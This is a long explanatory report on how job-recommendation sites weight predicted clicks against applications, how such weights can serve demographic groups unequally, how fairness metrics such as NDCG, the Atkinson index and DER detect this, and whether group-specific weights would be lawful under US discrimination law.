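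The gain is how much better off the person would be in the job than if they kept looking. If applying makes the person 1 unit worse off and they expect a 20% chance of success, the gain has to be at least 1 / 0.20 = 5 units for applying to be worthwhile. Tastes also vary in unrecorded ways, so an application becomes more likely, but never certain, as the gain rises above this threshold.

The invented figures below describe four people looking at the same job.

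| | Gain from the job | Cost of applying | Chance they expect | Gain needed to apply | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen applicant | 10 | 1 | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| Likes the job less | 7 | 1 | 20% | 5 | 2 |
| Has less time | 10 | 1.6 | 20% | 8 | 2 |
| Expects rejection | 10 | 1 | 12.5% | 8 | 2 |

The last three people have the same margin, so they apply equally often. If they also click equally often, no amount of click and application data will let the site tell them apart. In the later French field experiments, Bied and colleagues found that a vacancy's appeal and the chance of success both helped to predict applications, so a low application rate alone doesn't measure taste.

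The three people would still want different lists. In the earlier example, job A (30% chance of a click, 4% of an application) ranks above job B (15% and 10%) if the click weight is above about 0.29.

Suppose the person who likes the job less is fairly content in her current job and mostly wants to see what is on offer. Reading about an interesting job gives her much of what she wants, so her ideal click weight might be 0.6, and the recommender should show her A first.

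The person with less time wants a new job as much as the keen applicant does. Clicking on jobs she doesn't apply for uses up her limited free time, so her ideal click weight might be only 0.1, and she should see B first. If the site took her low application rate as a sign that she prefers browsing, it would raise her click weight when it should be low.

Expected rejection is harder to deal with. Suppose this person also has an ideal click weight of 0.1, but A is a senior post, and she would apply for it 12% of the time if she knew how good her chances were. A would then be worth 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.138 to her, against 0.105 for B. But the site bases its prediction on her present behaviour, so it predicts 4% and will put A first only if it uses a click weight above 0.29, far higher than her own. Even then, showing her A won't help unless something changes her mind about her chances,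 because she will still read about the job and leave. If her pessimism is justified, A may be a waste of her time, and she needs a ranking that takes her chances of being hired into account.

A group's low application rate could also result from which jobs the site shows its members. Fawaz (2019), in *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World*, points out that LinkedIn can observe clicks and applications only for jobs it has displayed. If the site shows a group few suitable jobs, its members will apply for few suitable jobs, whatever their preferences.

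### Evidence on constraints and expected rejection

Evidence from outside the click records helps a little. In *Gender-Specific Application Behavior, Matching, and the Residual Gender Earnings Gap*, Lochner and Merkl find that women in Germany are much less likely than men to apply for jobs at high-wage firms that demand a lot of flexibility, but equally likely to get the job if they apply. This could reflect constraints, such as having to collect children from school, or a dislike of unpredictable hours, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

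The time it takes to apply probably doesn't fully explain the gap in applications between women and men. *The Broken Rung* (2024) examines applications for promotion through an internal job portal, where women apply much less than men even though applying takes less than five minutes. To test whether women hold back because they expect discrimination, the study also looks at areas with many female colleagues and teams with a female supervisor, and finds a large gap there too.

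JobLeads found a different pattern. Its application gap was widest in fields where women are a minority, at nearly 36% in IT, and almost disappeared in health and pharmaceuticals, where women make up 72.5% of users. This fits the idea that women avoid applying where they think their chances are poor, but the women in each field may also differ in other ways. The promotion study tests this idea more directly, but it covers people who already work for the employer. Outsiders know less about the employer and may worry more about rejection.

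If women do expect rejection, they may be too pessimistic. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (2022) reports that, in most cases, women were more likely than men to get the jobs they applied for at the team's partner employers. But the team couldn't control for qualifications, and suggests that women may apply only when they meet every requirement.

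Success rates also cover only the applications people sent. If women apply only for jobs they are very likely to get, they will have a high success rate even if they were right to skip the rest. To find out whether their pessimism was justified, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the women had applied for the other jobs. The Danish study gives some reason to think such pessimism is sometimes justified. After accounting for applications, women were underrepresented in industries and occupations where earlier research had found discrimination against them, and overrepresented where it had found discrimination in their favour.

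### Most of the variation is within groups

Even a real difference between group averages can be a poor guide to individuals. On JobLeads, 23% of women and 15% of men looked for part-time jobs, so more than three quarters of women did not. Most women and most men applied for at least one job after clicking. Jones (2019), in *It's a myth that women and men want different things*, describes LinkedIn research on what people look for when deciding whether to apply, and concludes that men and women are much more alike than many assume.

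In the French simulation, Alfonso Naya and colleagues divided job seekers into five equal groups by how much their preference score changed. The score fell by an average of 0.671 in the worst-affected group and 0.087 in the least affected. As a rough comparison, the difference of 0.584 is four times the gap between men and women.

If the adjusted gap of 0.146 is close to the raw difference between men and women, gender accounts for at most about 15% of the variation in losses. A gap of that size between two equally large groups produces a variance of 0.146² / 4, or about 0.005, while the averages of the five groups have a variance of about 0.035. Gender's share is smaller if women are a minority or if losses vary much within the five groups.

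Nobody knows whether ideal click and apply weights are spread out in the same way. If they are, giving men and women separate weights would remove at most 15% of the squared loss described earlier, the part that comes from the difference between the two group averages. The rest would come from differences among women and among men, such as between a mother who needs to be home by four and a woman of the same age who can take a job anywhere in the country.

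## How can a platform tell that its weighting serves groups unequally?

A platform can tell whether its weighting serves groups unequally by trying different weights on live users and comparing each group's outcomes, provided it measures something that users value. Most fairness checks are easier to run, but they can't detect this problem because they test whether each model predicts equally well for every group, which doesn't depend on the weights.

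### Accurate models, unequal results

In the two-job example, the predictions are right for both groups, yet the shared weights give the minority the job it likes less. Hsu and colleagues set up their simulations similarly. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case where the user took the action than to a random case where the user did not. Across four datasets, with two predicted actions in each, the AUCs for the 80% and 20% groups never differed by more than 0.018. The researchers then gave the groups different ideal weights, which couldn't affect the AUCs.

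Testing the finished ranking is better, but it can also miss the problem. LinkedIn uses a measure called NDCG, which gives credit for each relevant item, with less credit the further down the list it appears. If a user applies for only one of the jobs shown, the list scores 1 when that job is at the top and 1 / log₂(3), or 0.63, when it is second. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant differences in NDCG across racial and ethnic groups for one LinkedIn system, apparently its job recommender.

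That test would also find nothing wrong in the two-job example. Users with the same features see the same list and, by assumption, click and apply at the same rates, so their average NDCG is the same in both groups whatever the weights. To detect the problem, the site would have to count an application as worth more when a minority user makes it, which it could do only if it already knew the ideal weights.

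Fair models can also produce an unfair ranking when combined for a different reason. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) describes four books, two by white authors and two by non-white authors. One model predicts clicks and another predicts ratings. Either model alone would rank the books by non-white authors first and last, with the books by white authors in between. Multiplying the two predictions puts both books by white authors on top. A weighted sum would not do this in the example, because each book's two predictions add up to 0.5, but sums can fail in similar ways.

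Wang and colleagues also found that such failures were mostly avoidable in practice. In several datasets and a large live recommender, making each model fair separately largely made the whole system fair. But they tested fairness to the people whose items a system ranks, not to the people looking at the list.

### Where LinkedIn's rules put the weights

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes LinkedIn's policy, which separates two kinds of fairness: "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity."

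Equal treatment is a standard for the models. When a model allocates something scarce, such as places in a recruiter's search results, candidates with the same score should be equally likely to turn out well, whatever their group. LinkedIn doesn't treat the chance to view job recommendations as scarce, so the test there is whether model performance and product metrics reach a minimum standard in every group. Product equity covers the product's goals, policies and design, including research into the barriers that particular groups face.

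The weights seem to belong mainly to product equity, because they express the product's goals. According to Hsu and colleagues, a product manager sets them by guessing what users prefer. LinkedIn says that its AI engineers shouldn't have to make consequential trade-offs between kinds of fairness. A bad weighting might still show up in the equal-treatment test through the product metrics, but a minimum standard is a weak check. In the two-job example, minority users get 63% of the value of their best job, which would pass a minimum of 60%.

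A case study in the same paper suggests how a platform could miss the problem. It concerns People Also Viewed, a list of members' profiles rather than jobs. The engineers found that the model scored women's profiles too low and corrected the scores. They reported no gap on the viewers' side, because the model used no information about the viewer. But a model that ignores the viewer can produce a list that suits the larger group, as Ling and Ziani's example showed. The shares of men and women among the viewers differed by 29 percentage points, so if men and women wanted different lists, one gender would have had far more influence on the average.

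### Three sources of a utility gap

Even if a site has a good measure of utility and finds that the majority gets more of it, the weights may not be the reason. Hsu and colleagues split the gap into three parts: one due to kinds of users found mainly in the majority, one between users who are alike except for their group, and one due to kinds of users found mainly in the minority.

The like-for-like part uses the shared population mentioned earlier. Each set of features gets an importance proportional to

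(share of the majority × share of the minority) / (share of the majority + share of the minority)

and the site then rescales these figures to add up to 1. An invented example has only two fields of work:

| | Majority users in this field | Minority users in this field | Share of the shared population | Utility, majority user | Utility, minority user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 60% | 20% | 36% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
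| Office work | 40% | 80% | 64% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Average utility is 0.26 in the majority and 0.12 in the minority, a gap of 0.14. In the shared population, the averages would be 0.236 and 0.136. The three parts are then:

- **Users found mainly in the majority:** 0.26 − 0.236 = 0.024. Construction workers get better recommendations, and more of the majority work in construction.
- **Like-for-like users:** 0.236 − 0.136 = 0.100.
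- **Users found mainly in the minority:** 0.136 − 0.12 = 0.016. Office workers get worse recommendations, and more of the minority work in offices.

About 71% of the gap is between comparable users, so most of the gap would remain even if recommendations for office workers improved to match those for construction workers.

The split becomes harder to use as the site collects more data about its users. Everyone has a counterpart in the other group when the site records only which of two fields they work in, but hardly anyone does once it has years of their browsing history, so the site has to decide which differences to ignore. If the features identified each person's group perfectly, there would be no shared population.

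Even a large like-for-like gap doesn't prove that the weights are at fault. In the two-job example, some of the gap would remain even if each group saw its own best job. A platform can learn more by comparing each group with itself under different weights. If giving applications more weight makes minority users do much better and majority users slightly worse, the current weights are probably too close to the majority's ideal.

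### Inequality between individual users

Before LinkedIn had a measure for comparing named groups in its A/B tests, it had one for inequality between individuals. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, used the Atkinson index, which economists developed to compare income distributions:

index = 1 − (average of x^(1 − ε))^(1 / (1 − ε)) / (average of x)

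Here x is a user's value on some metric, such as visits or applications, and ε is how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is 0 if everyone has the same value. An index of 0.03 means the decision-maker would give up 3% of the total to have the rest shared equally. To find ε, the researchers ask people questions such as how many of a million weekly visits they would give up to reduce the more active half of users' share of visits from 95% to 70%.

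With ε at 0.5, the index for the two-job example is about 0.033 if everyone sees job A and 0.002 if everyone sees job B. Showing A is less equal, but A's average utility is 36% higher, so a decision-maker with this ε would still choose it.

LinkedIn applied the index to thousands of experiments and found that changes with no effect on an average often still affected some users, though Saint-Jacques and colleagues don't give a figure for this. In one experiment, promoting a feature didn't harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. A new set of ranking weights could likewise leave total applications unchanged while some users apply more and others less.

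An inequality index needs no information about group membership, so it can detect inequality between groups that nobody thought to check. For the same reason, it can't show which group lost. If unemployed people use a site more than anyone else and new weights drive some of them away, inequality in visits may fall. An experiment that includes only some of the site's members can also mislead. If it covers only moderately and very active members and helps the moderately active ones, inequality falls within the experiment but may rise across the site, because the least active members don't benefit.

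### Deviation from Equal Representation

To compare named groups, Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, introduced Deviation from Equal Representation, or DER. For k groups, the site takes each group's average on a non-negative metric and divides it by the sum of all the groups' averages to get a share. Then

DER = k / (k − 1) × sum of (share − 1/k)²

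which for two groups with averages u₁ and u₂ simplifies to

DER = ((u₁ − u₂) / (u₁ + u₂))²

The original measure is 0 when the groups' averages are equal and 1 when only one group gets anything. Hsu and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that a higher score means more equality. They still write that equal averages give 0, which is true of the original measure, but their formula gives 1. The scores below use the formula.

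| | Majority average | Minority average | Score (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees A | 0.196 | 0.066 | 0.75 |
| Everyone sees B | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.99 |
| From A, only the majority loses | 0.130 | 0.066 | 0.89 |
| From A, both groups lose | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.98 |
| From A, both gain, the majority by more | 0.216 | 0.081 | 0.79 |

For job A, dividing the difference of 0.130 by the sum of 0.262 gives about 0.50. Squaring that gives about 0.25, and subtracting this from 1 leaves about 0.75.

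The third and fourth rows show the measure's main weakness. The score rises from 0.75 to 0.89 merely because the better-off group loses, and it can reach 0.98 when everybody is worse off. A site therefore needs to look at each group's average alongside the score. More usefully, the score also rises in the last row, where the majority gains more in absolute terms but the minority gains more relative to what it had.

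Squaring also makes moderate gaps look small. When one group gets two thirds as much as the other, the score is still 0.96. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a gap counts the same whether the minority is 20% of users or 2%.

Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number doesn't change DER, but DER doesn't solve the problem of comparing utility between groups. If the site makes one click worth 1 to everyone, as in one of the earlier conversions, job A scores 0.89 and job B scores 0.57. A now looks like the more equal choice, although preferences and behaviour haven't changed. DER is easier to interpret for an outcome with a natural unit, such as hires per user.

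LinkedIn uses DER to raise alerts about experiments. In 2021 the company ran more than 100 experiments to get members to visit more often, and held back 2% of members from all of them as a comparison group. The programme increased job views and page views overall but moved men and women further from parity. Previously inactive men responded more, while previously inactive women visited less than they would have without the changes. The effect had faded by January 2022. Friedberg and colleagues say that parity is not the same as fairness, because groups may want different things, so an alert is a reason to investigate.

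### Guessing who belongs to which group

LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members, and the people who report it may not be typical. For everyone else, Osoba and colleagues estimate the probability of belonging to each group from surname and location, using US census tables. A member with a 70% chance of belonging to one group and a 30% chance of belonging to another counts towards both groups' averages in those proportions.

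This avoids labelling anybody, but it can hide a gap. Suppose two groups are the same size, with true average utilities of 0.196 and 0.066. Half the users have a 70% chance of belonging to the first group, and the other half have a 30% chance. Even if these probabilities are exactly right, the half more likely to be in the first group has an average utility of 0.157 and the other half has 0.105. The estimated group averages are then

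first group: 0.7 × 0.157 + 0.3 × 0.105 = 0.141

second group: 0.3 × 0.157 + 0.7 × 0.105 = 0.121

The gap shrinks from 0.130 to 0.021, and the DER score rises from 0.75 to 0.99. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain probability estimates pull measured gaps towards zero. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) adds that these estimates may be much less accurate for the smallest groups, which can substantially distort the comparison.

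These problems make LinkedIn's finding of no significant differences less reassuring. Its confidence intervals don't include the error in the estimated probabilities. The company also reports a disparity only when the groups' intervals don't overlap. For two independent groups with equally wide intervals, this rule requires a difference about 1.4 times as large as a direct test would at the same confidence level. Some caution is reasonable when comparing six groups, but it makes a real gap easier to miss.

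The test also left out members outside the United States and members in some states with stricter privacy laws. Probably because of these exclusions, every group it included had an NDCG below 80% of the figure for the full test data.

### Choosing an outcome, and measuring it

The choice of outcome can matter more than the choice of inequality measure. In the two-job example, a DER score based on clicks or applications would be a perfect 1 for either job, because both groups behave alike. Even a better outcome, such as return visits, can miss part of what users value. Hsu and colleagues note that a site may never observe some of it, such as whether a user agrees with an employer's mission. If one group cares more about such things, its losses may not appear in any metric.

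Hires are a noisy outcome because few users are hired in any given week, and many of the reasons are unrelated to the site. In a test with 40,000 users, if 20% belong to the minority and one user in a thousand is hired, the minority would have about 8 hires. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 3. A 37% loss would reduce it to 5, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

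Friedberg and colleagues found a related problem with the margins of error. In experiments with about 40,000 members, their quick formula for the uncertainty in DER differed from slower resampling methods by a factor of up to 2.5, though the gap shrank with more members. In simulations of 1,000 experiments at a time, their alerts caught 96% of the largest changes in DER and raised no false alarms. The simulations were designed to resemble LinkedIn's data, so a smaller site couldn't expect the same results.

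Noise also makes groups look more unequal than they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that it biases the usual summaries of differences between groups upwards. For example, the expected variance between measured group averages is the true variance plus the average squared standard error. DER should have the same problem when groups are close to equal, because its formula squares random differences, which stops them cancelling out. If two groups both have a true average of 0.10, measured with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02, their expected score is about 0.99 instead of 1, the same score that job B gets for a real gap.

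If a site tests two sets of weights on equal numbers of users, the bias from noise largely cancels when it compares their scores. If one version reaches far fewer users, that version will look less equal. Lum and colleagues correct for the noise, and in one income dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant were not significant after the correction. Leaving out the smallest groups would also reduce the noise, but those groups already have the least influence on a global weighting.

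## Would separate weights for each group be unlawful discrimination?

In the United States, using different weights for men and women would probably count as disparate treatment, even if the job site had good intentions. The weights would then be unlawful if employment law covers the site, which courts haven't settled. Using the same weights for everyone could also be unlawful, because US law can prohibit a neutral practice that burdens one group without good reason. No court appears to have ruled on the weights in a recommender, so lawyers have to reason from cases about exams, pensions and advertising. Hsu and colleagues say sites avoid group-specific weights because of disparate treatment, but they don't analyse the law.

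### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main US statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A separate act protects people aged 40 and over from age discrimination. Under Title VII, an employer may not refuse to hire people, or give them worse pay or conditions, because of a protected characteristic. Employment agencies may not "fail or refuse to refer for employment" anyone because of such a characteristic, or classify people on that basis.

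These rules prohibit disparate treatment. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant acted because of the characteristic, but not that the defendant was hostile.

Disparate impact came later. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has up to three steps:

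1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant refuses to adopt an available alternative that meets its needs with less disparity.

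### Is a job site an employment agency?

LinkedIn does not employ the people who look for work on its site, so their best argument under Title VII is that the site is an employment agency. The statute defines an agency as anyone who regularly undertakes, paid or unpaid, to find employees for an employer or to find people opportunities to work. In its compliance manual, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, calls this definition broad.

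A site that recommends vacancies seems to fit the legal definition of an employment agency, but courts have sometimes read that definition narrowly. In *Brush v. San Francisco Newspaper Printing Co.* (1970), a federal court in California held that a newspaper wasn't an employment agency just because it printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. A recommender does more than print advertisements, since it chooses which ones to show each user.

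In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a judge of the same court considered software that screens job applications. She rejected the claim that the software's maker was an employment agency, but let the case continue on the theory that the maker acted as the employers' agent. The decision does not settle whether a job site is either of these. Finding vacancies for people is closer to an employment agency's traditional work than screening applications is, and a site that ranks jobs for its own users may not be acting for any particular employer.

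State law may reach further. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a woman said Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex, and a California appeal court let her sue under a state civil rights law. The court also rejected Facebook's defence, at that stage, that federal law protects websites from liability for what others post.

### The three designs under Title VII

If Title VII does cover a job site, the three ways of setting weights carry different risks.

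| Design | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific weights | Very likely, because group membership changes the order of the list | Possible if one group ends up with worse outcomes |
| Global weighting, set without group data | Unlikely, unless the site chose it in order to harm a group | Possible but hard to prove |
| Global weighting, chosen after comparing group outcomes | Disputed | Less likely if the change narrows the gap |

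With group-specific weights in the two-job example, majority users would see job A first, and minority users with the same features would see job B first. Changing only a user's recorded group would change their list, which is strong evidence that the site treats users differently because of their group.

Title VII protects individuals, which weakens the defence that separate weights give each group the job it values more. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but many women don't outlive the average man, and the Supreme Court held the policy unlawful. Group-specific weights would also treat individuals according to their group's average, even if a site had measured the groups' preferences perfectly.

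A benign motive does not help much either. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about promotion exams, the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that a city had acted because of race "however well intentioned or benevolent" its aim might have seemed. The Court took a similar view in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), where a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs involving lead to protect any children they might have.

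A site might also argue that the order of a list is too trivial to count as discrimination. That argument is weaker since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), in which the Court held that an employee challenging a job transfer needs to show only "some harm", which need not be significant. Moving a suitable vacancy from first place to second may cause no harm, but if it is so far down the list that a user never sees it, that user loses the chance to apply.

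Members of the majority can sue on the same terms as anyone else. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer, the state of Ohio, had denied her one job and removed her from another because of her sexual orientation. A lower court required her to produce extra evidence at the start because she belonged to a majority group (Coyle, *Items of note in the Supreme Court's reverse discrimination decision*, 2025). The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, 2025) and sent the case back without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

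With group-specific weights, though, the plaintiff could easily be a woman. Women on JobLeads applied for lower-paid jobs than men did. If a site gave applications more weight only for women, lower-paid jobs might move up their lists. A woman who found that a man with the same CV saw better-paid jobs would have an obvious complaint, even if the site had meant to help her.

The law treats age differently. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. Weights that helped users over 40 would therefore be legally safer than weights that helped women, as long as they did help.

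### A global weighting set without group data

A site that never looks at group membership is unlikely to commit disparate treatment by accident. Knowing about a disparity isn't enough to make it disparate treatment. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans that plainly favoured men, because the state had accepted that effect but hadn't adopted the policy to produce it.

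Disparate impact is the more natural claim for users the weights serve badly, but it doesn't fit the problem well. In the two-job example, the minority loses only utility, which the law doesn't measure. Under the EEOC's traditional rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. In *Ricci*, 37.5% of Black candidates and 64% of white candidates passed the captain's exam, a ratio of 59%. In the two-job example, the ratio for clicks or applications is 100%, because both groups behave alike.

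A plaintiff would have a better case if the weights affected who got work. Suppose 5% of majority users and 3% of minority users got an interview through the site each month, so the minority rate was 60% of the majority rate. The plaintiff would still have to show that the weights caused the difference, which might instead come from retrieval, the predictions or the employers.

The site's own A/B tests could supply that proof. If a random group of users got a higher apply weight and the interview gap narrowed, that would show the weights contribute to the gap. The higher weight would also be an alternative for the third step of the case, and the test would measure how many clicks or how much revenue the company would lose by using it.

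The second step would be hard for both sides to argue, because Congress wrote "the position in question" with an employer filling a particular job in mind. A site that ranks millions of jobs would presumably argue that its weights help people find suitable work. That argument would be easier to make for a site that maximises qualified applications than for one that maximises clicks on paid advertisements.

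### A global weighting chosen after comparing groups

Suppose the site discovers that minority users do badly and raises the apply weight for everyone. All users get the same formula, but group outcomes prompted the change. *Ricci* is the closest precedent, and it supports arguments both for and against the change being lawful.

New Haven used exams to choose firefighters for promotion, counting the written part for 60% of the score and the oral part for 40%. Based on the results, no Black candidate was eligible for any of the vacant lieutenant or captain posts. The city threw out the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

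A lower court had sided with the city, partly because the city had discarded everyone's results and promoted nobody. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it discards results in this way. A large disparity is not enough, because the exam might be job-related and there might be no equally good alternative.

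The city had argued that there was one. If it had weighted the written part at 30% and the oral part at 70%, it could have considered two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. This is much like changing the weights in a recommender.

The U.S. Supreme Court found no evidence that the alternative formula was equally valid. It added that changing the formula "could well have violated" a separate ban on altering test scores because of race. That ban probably doesn't apply directly to a job recommender, which ranks jobs for a person rather than measuring the person's ability. But the passage suggests that a court might be suspicious of weights chosen for their effect on particular groups, even if everyone gets the same weights.

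The same opinion gives employers more freedom before they hold a test, when they may consider how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". The majority stressed that New Haven's candidates had studied for months under rules they knew in advance.

Users of a job site haven't prepared for its rankings as candidates prepare for an exam, and nobody has earned a place in next week's list under this week's weights. Sites also adjust their weights all the time. Changing the weights therefore seems closer to designing the next exam than to rescoring the last one. A court could disagree, since the site would already have seen the results by group and many of the same people would use the new version.

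The site's purpose would matter too. Its legal position would be stronger if it aimed to serve poorly served users better, and weaker if it adjusted the weights until men and women got a set share of interviews. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, treats even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. One authority it cites for this is Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to review a Virginia school's admissions policy. That refusal left in place an appeal court's decision upholding the policy.

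In the two-job model, group-specific weights let both groups see their best job, and nobody loses. If the site changes the shared weights so that everyone sees job B, minority users gain at the majority's expense. Yet the second change is probably easier to defend under Title VII, because the site doesn't use anyone's group to decide what that person sees.

### Federal enforcement, private suits and state law

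Title VII's disparate-impact provision is still law, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, according to an internal memo that the Associated Press obtained.

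The Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, telling the EEOC that the agency's guidelines on hiring tests were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to make decisions based on race. It also read the statute as a tool for uncovering probable intentional discrimination. On this reading, a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" to a valid business purpose, and an alternative doesn't count unless it works equally well at no greater cost. Almost any sincere method of tuning a recommender would pass. If fairer weights reduced visits by a tenth of a percent, the site could probably reject them.

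Parts of this reading are hard to reconcile with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act's stated purposes included restoring the meaning that "business necessity" had before *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), a decision that favoured employers. Its provision on alternatives refers to the law as it stood the day before that decision. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Wards Cove* for its demanding view of alternatives, though it also cites an earlier opinion in which four justices made a similar point about cost.

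The Supreme Court may still be receptive to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, which borrows heavily from the Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). That ruling limited a comparable part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office's opinion doesn't cover age discrimination, for which the Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2005.

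The EEOC also plans to withdraw much of its guidance on hiring tests. It sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the government had scheduled final action for November 2026 and the change to take effect in January 2027.

Workers can still bring private lawsuits. The June opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a new law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims remain. A worker has to file a complaint with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can go to court even if the agency does nothing. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk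 to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). A company that relied on the opinion and stopped checking its outcomes could still lose a private case.

Several states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. California's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, mention systems that direct job advertisements to targeted groups. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. A national site would probably have to use one set of weights that satisfies the strictest of these states, or use different weights in different states.

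### Can a classification correct a disadvantage?

Legal scholars have long disagreed about the purpose of discrimination law. Some say it is to stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex, a view often called anti-classification. Others hold the anti-subordination view, that it is to stop decision-makers from keeping disadvantaged groups in an inferior position. Under this second view, a site that uses group membership to correct a disadvantage may be serving the law's purpose.

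Some scholars think that even the current rules allow separate weights. Deborah Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that using race to decide which other information an algorithm should rely on isn't always disparate treatment. Group-specific weights are similar, because the site would use group membership to decide how much a predicted click should count, without giving anyone extra points for being a woman.

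Pauline Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that removing an unjustified disadvantage isn't preferential treatment, so the designer doesn't need the special justification that affirmative action requires. This supports the third design better than the first, because a site that rejects a shared weighting for failing one group is correcting a design flaw, while a site with separate weights uses group membership every time someone visits.

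The opposing view has more support from recent Supreme Court decisions. In *Ricci*, the Court focused on what the city did and gave little weight to its ultimate aim, and in 2023 it ended the use of race in most university admissions. The Court's reasoning in *Manhart* against relying on true generalisations also applies to Hellman's argument, because the pension fund could equally have said that it used sex only to interpret other information.

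Hiding group membership from the live system doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2019), whom Hsu and colleagues cite on disparate treatment, studied methods that use group data to train a model but not to apply it. In a simulated hiring problem, such a model favoured candidates with long hair because hair length correlated with sex, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. A shared click weight can't treat people differently based on a proxy for group membership, but weights that vary with behaviour might.

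Another, older exception covers affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, and in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) it allowed an employer to consider sex in a promotion. Both plans addressed a marked imbalance in jobs where the favoured group had traditionally been missing, and neither excluded other workers entirely.

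The EEOC (2026) withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans in June 2026, saying that they conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions. Employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the withdrawal doesn't reverse *Weber* or *Johnson*. However, the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases have undermined those decisions.

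Even if those decisions survive, they don't apply well to weights that match a group's tastes. A site that learned which jobs women already apply for and showed them more of those would do nothing about women's absence from other occupations, and might make it worse. An affirmative action plan would more likely show women jobs they don't usually apply for.

### Meta's settlement

A 2022 settlement with the US government required Meta to use estimated demographics in delivering advertisements. The Justice Department had alleged under the Fair Housing Act that Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram discriminated through both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, and agreed to build a system that would reduce differences in who saw the advertisements. It said it would extend the system to job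 advertisements.

Meta's system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. If the two groups differ too much, the system changes how the advertisement competes for later viewers. Meta estimates race from surname and location, much as LinkedIn does in its fairness tests, and says the system uses group totals and is not given each person's characteristics. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference to 10% or less for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity.

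This supports the view that using demographics to correct a disparity can be lawful, since the Justice Department asked for the system and a court agreed to supervise it until June 2026. But no court decided whether the system was lawful, and the case wasn't about employment. A similar system for job advertisements would be hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's later opinion on Title VII.

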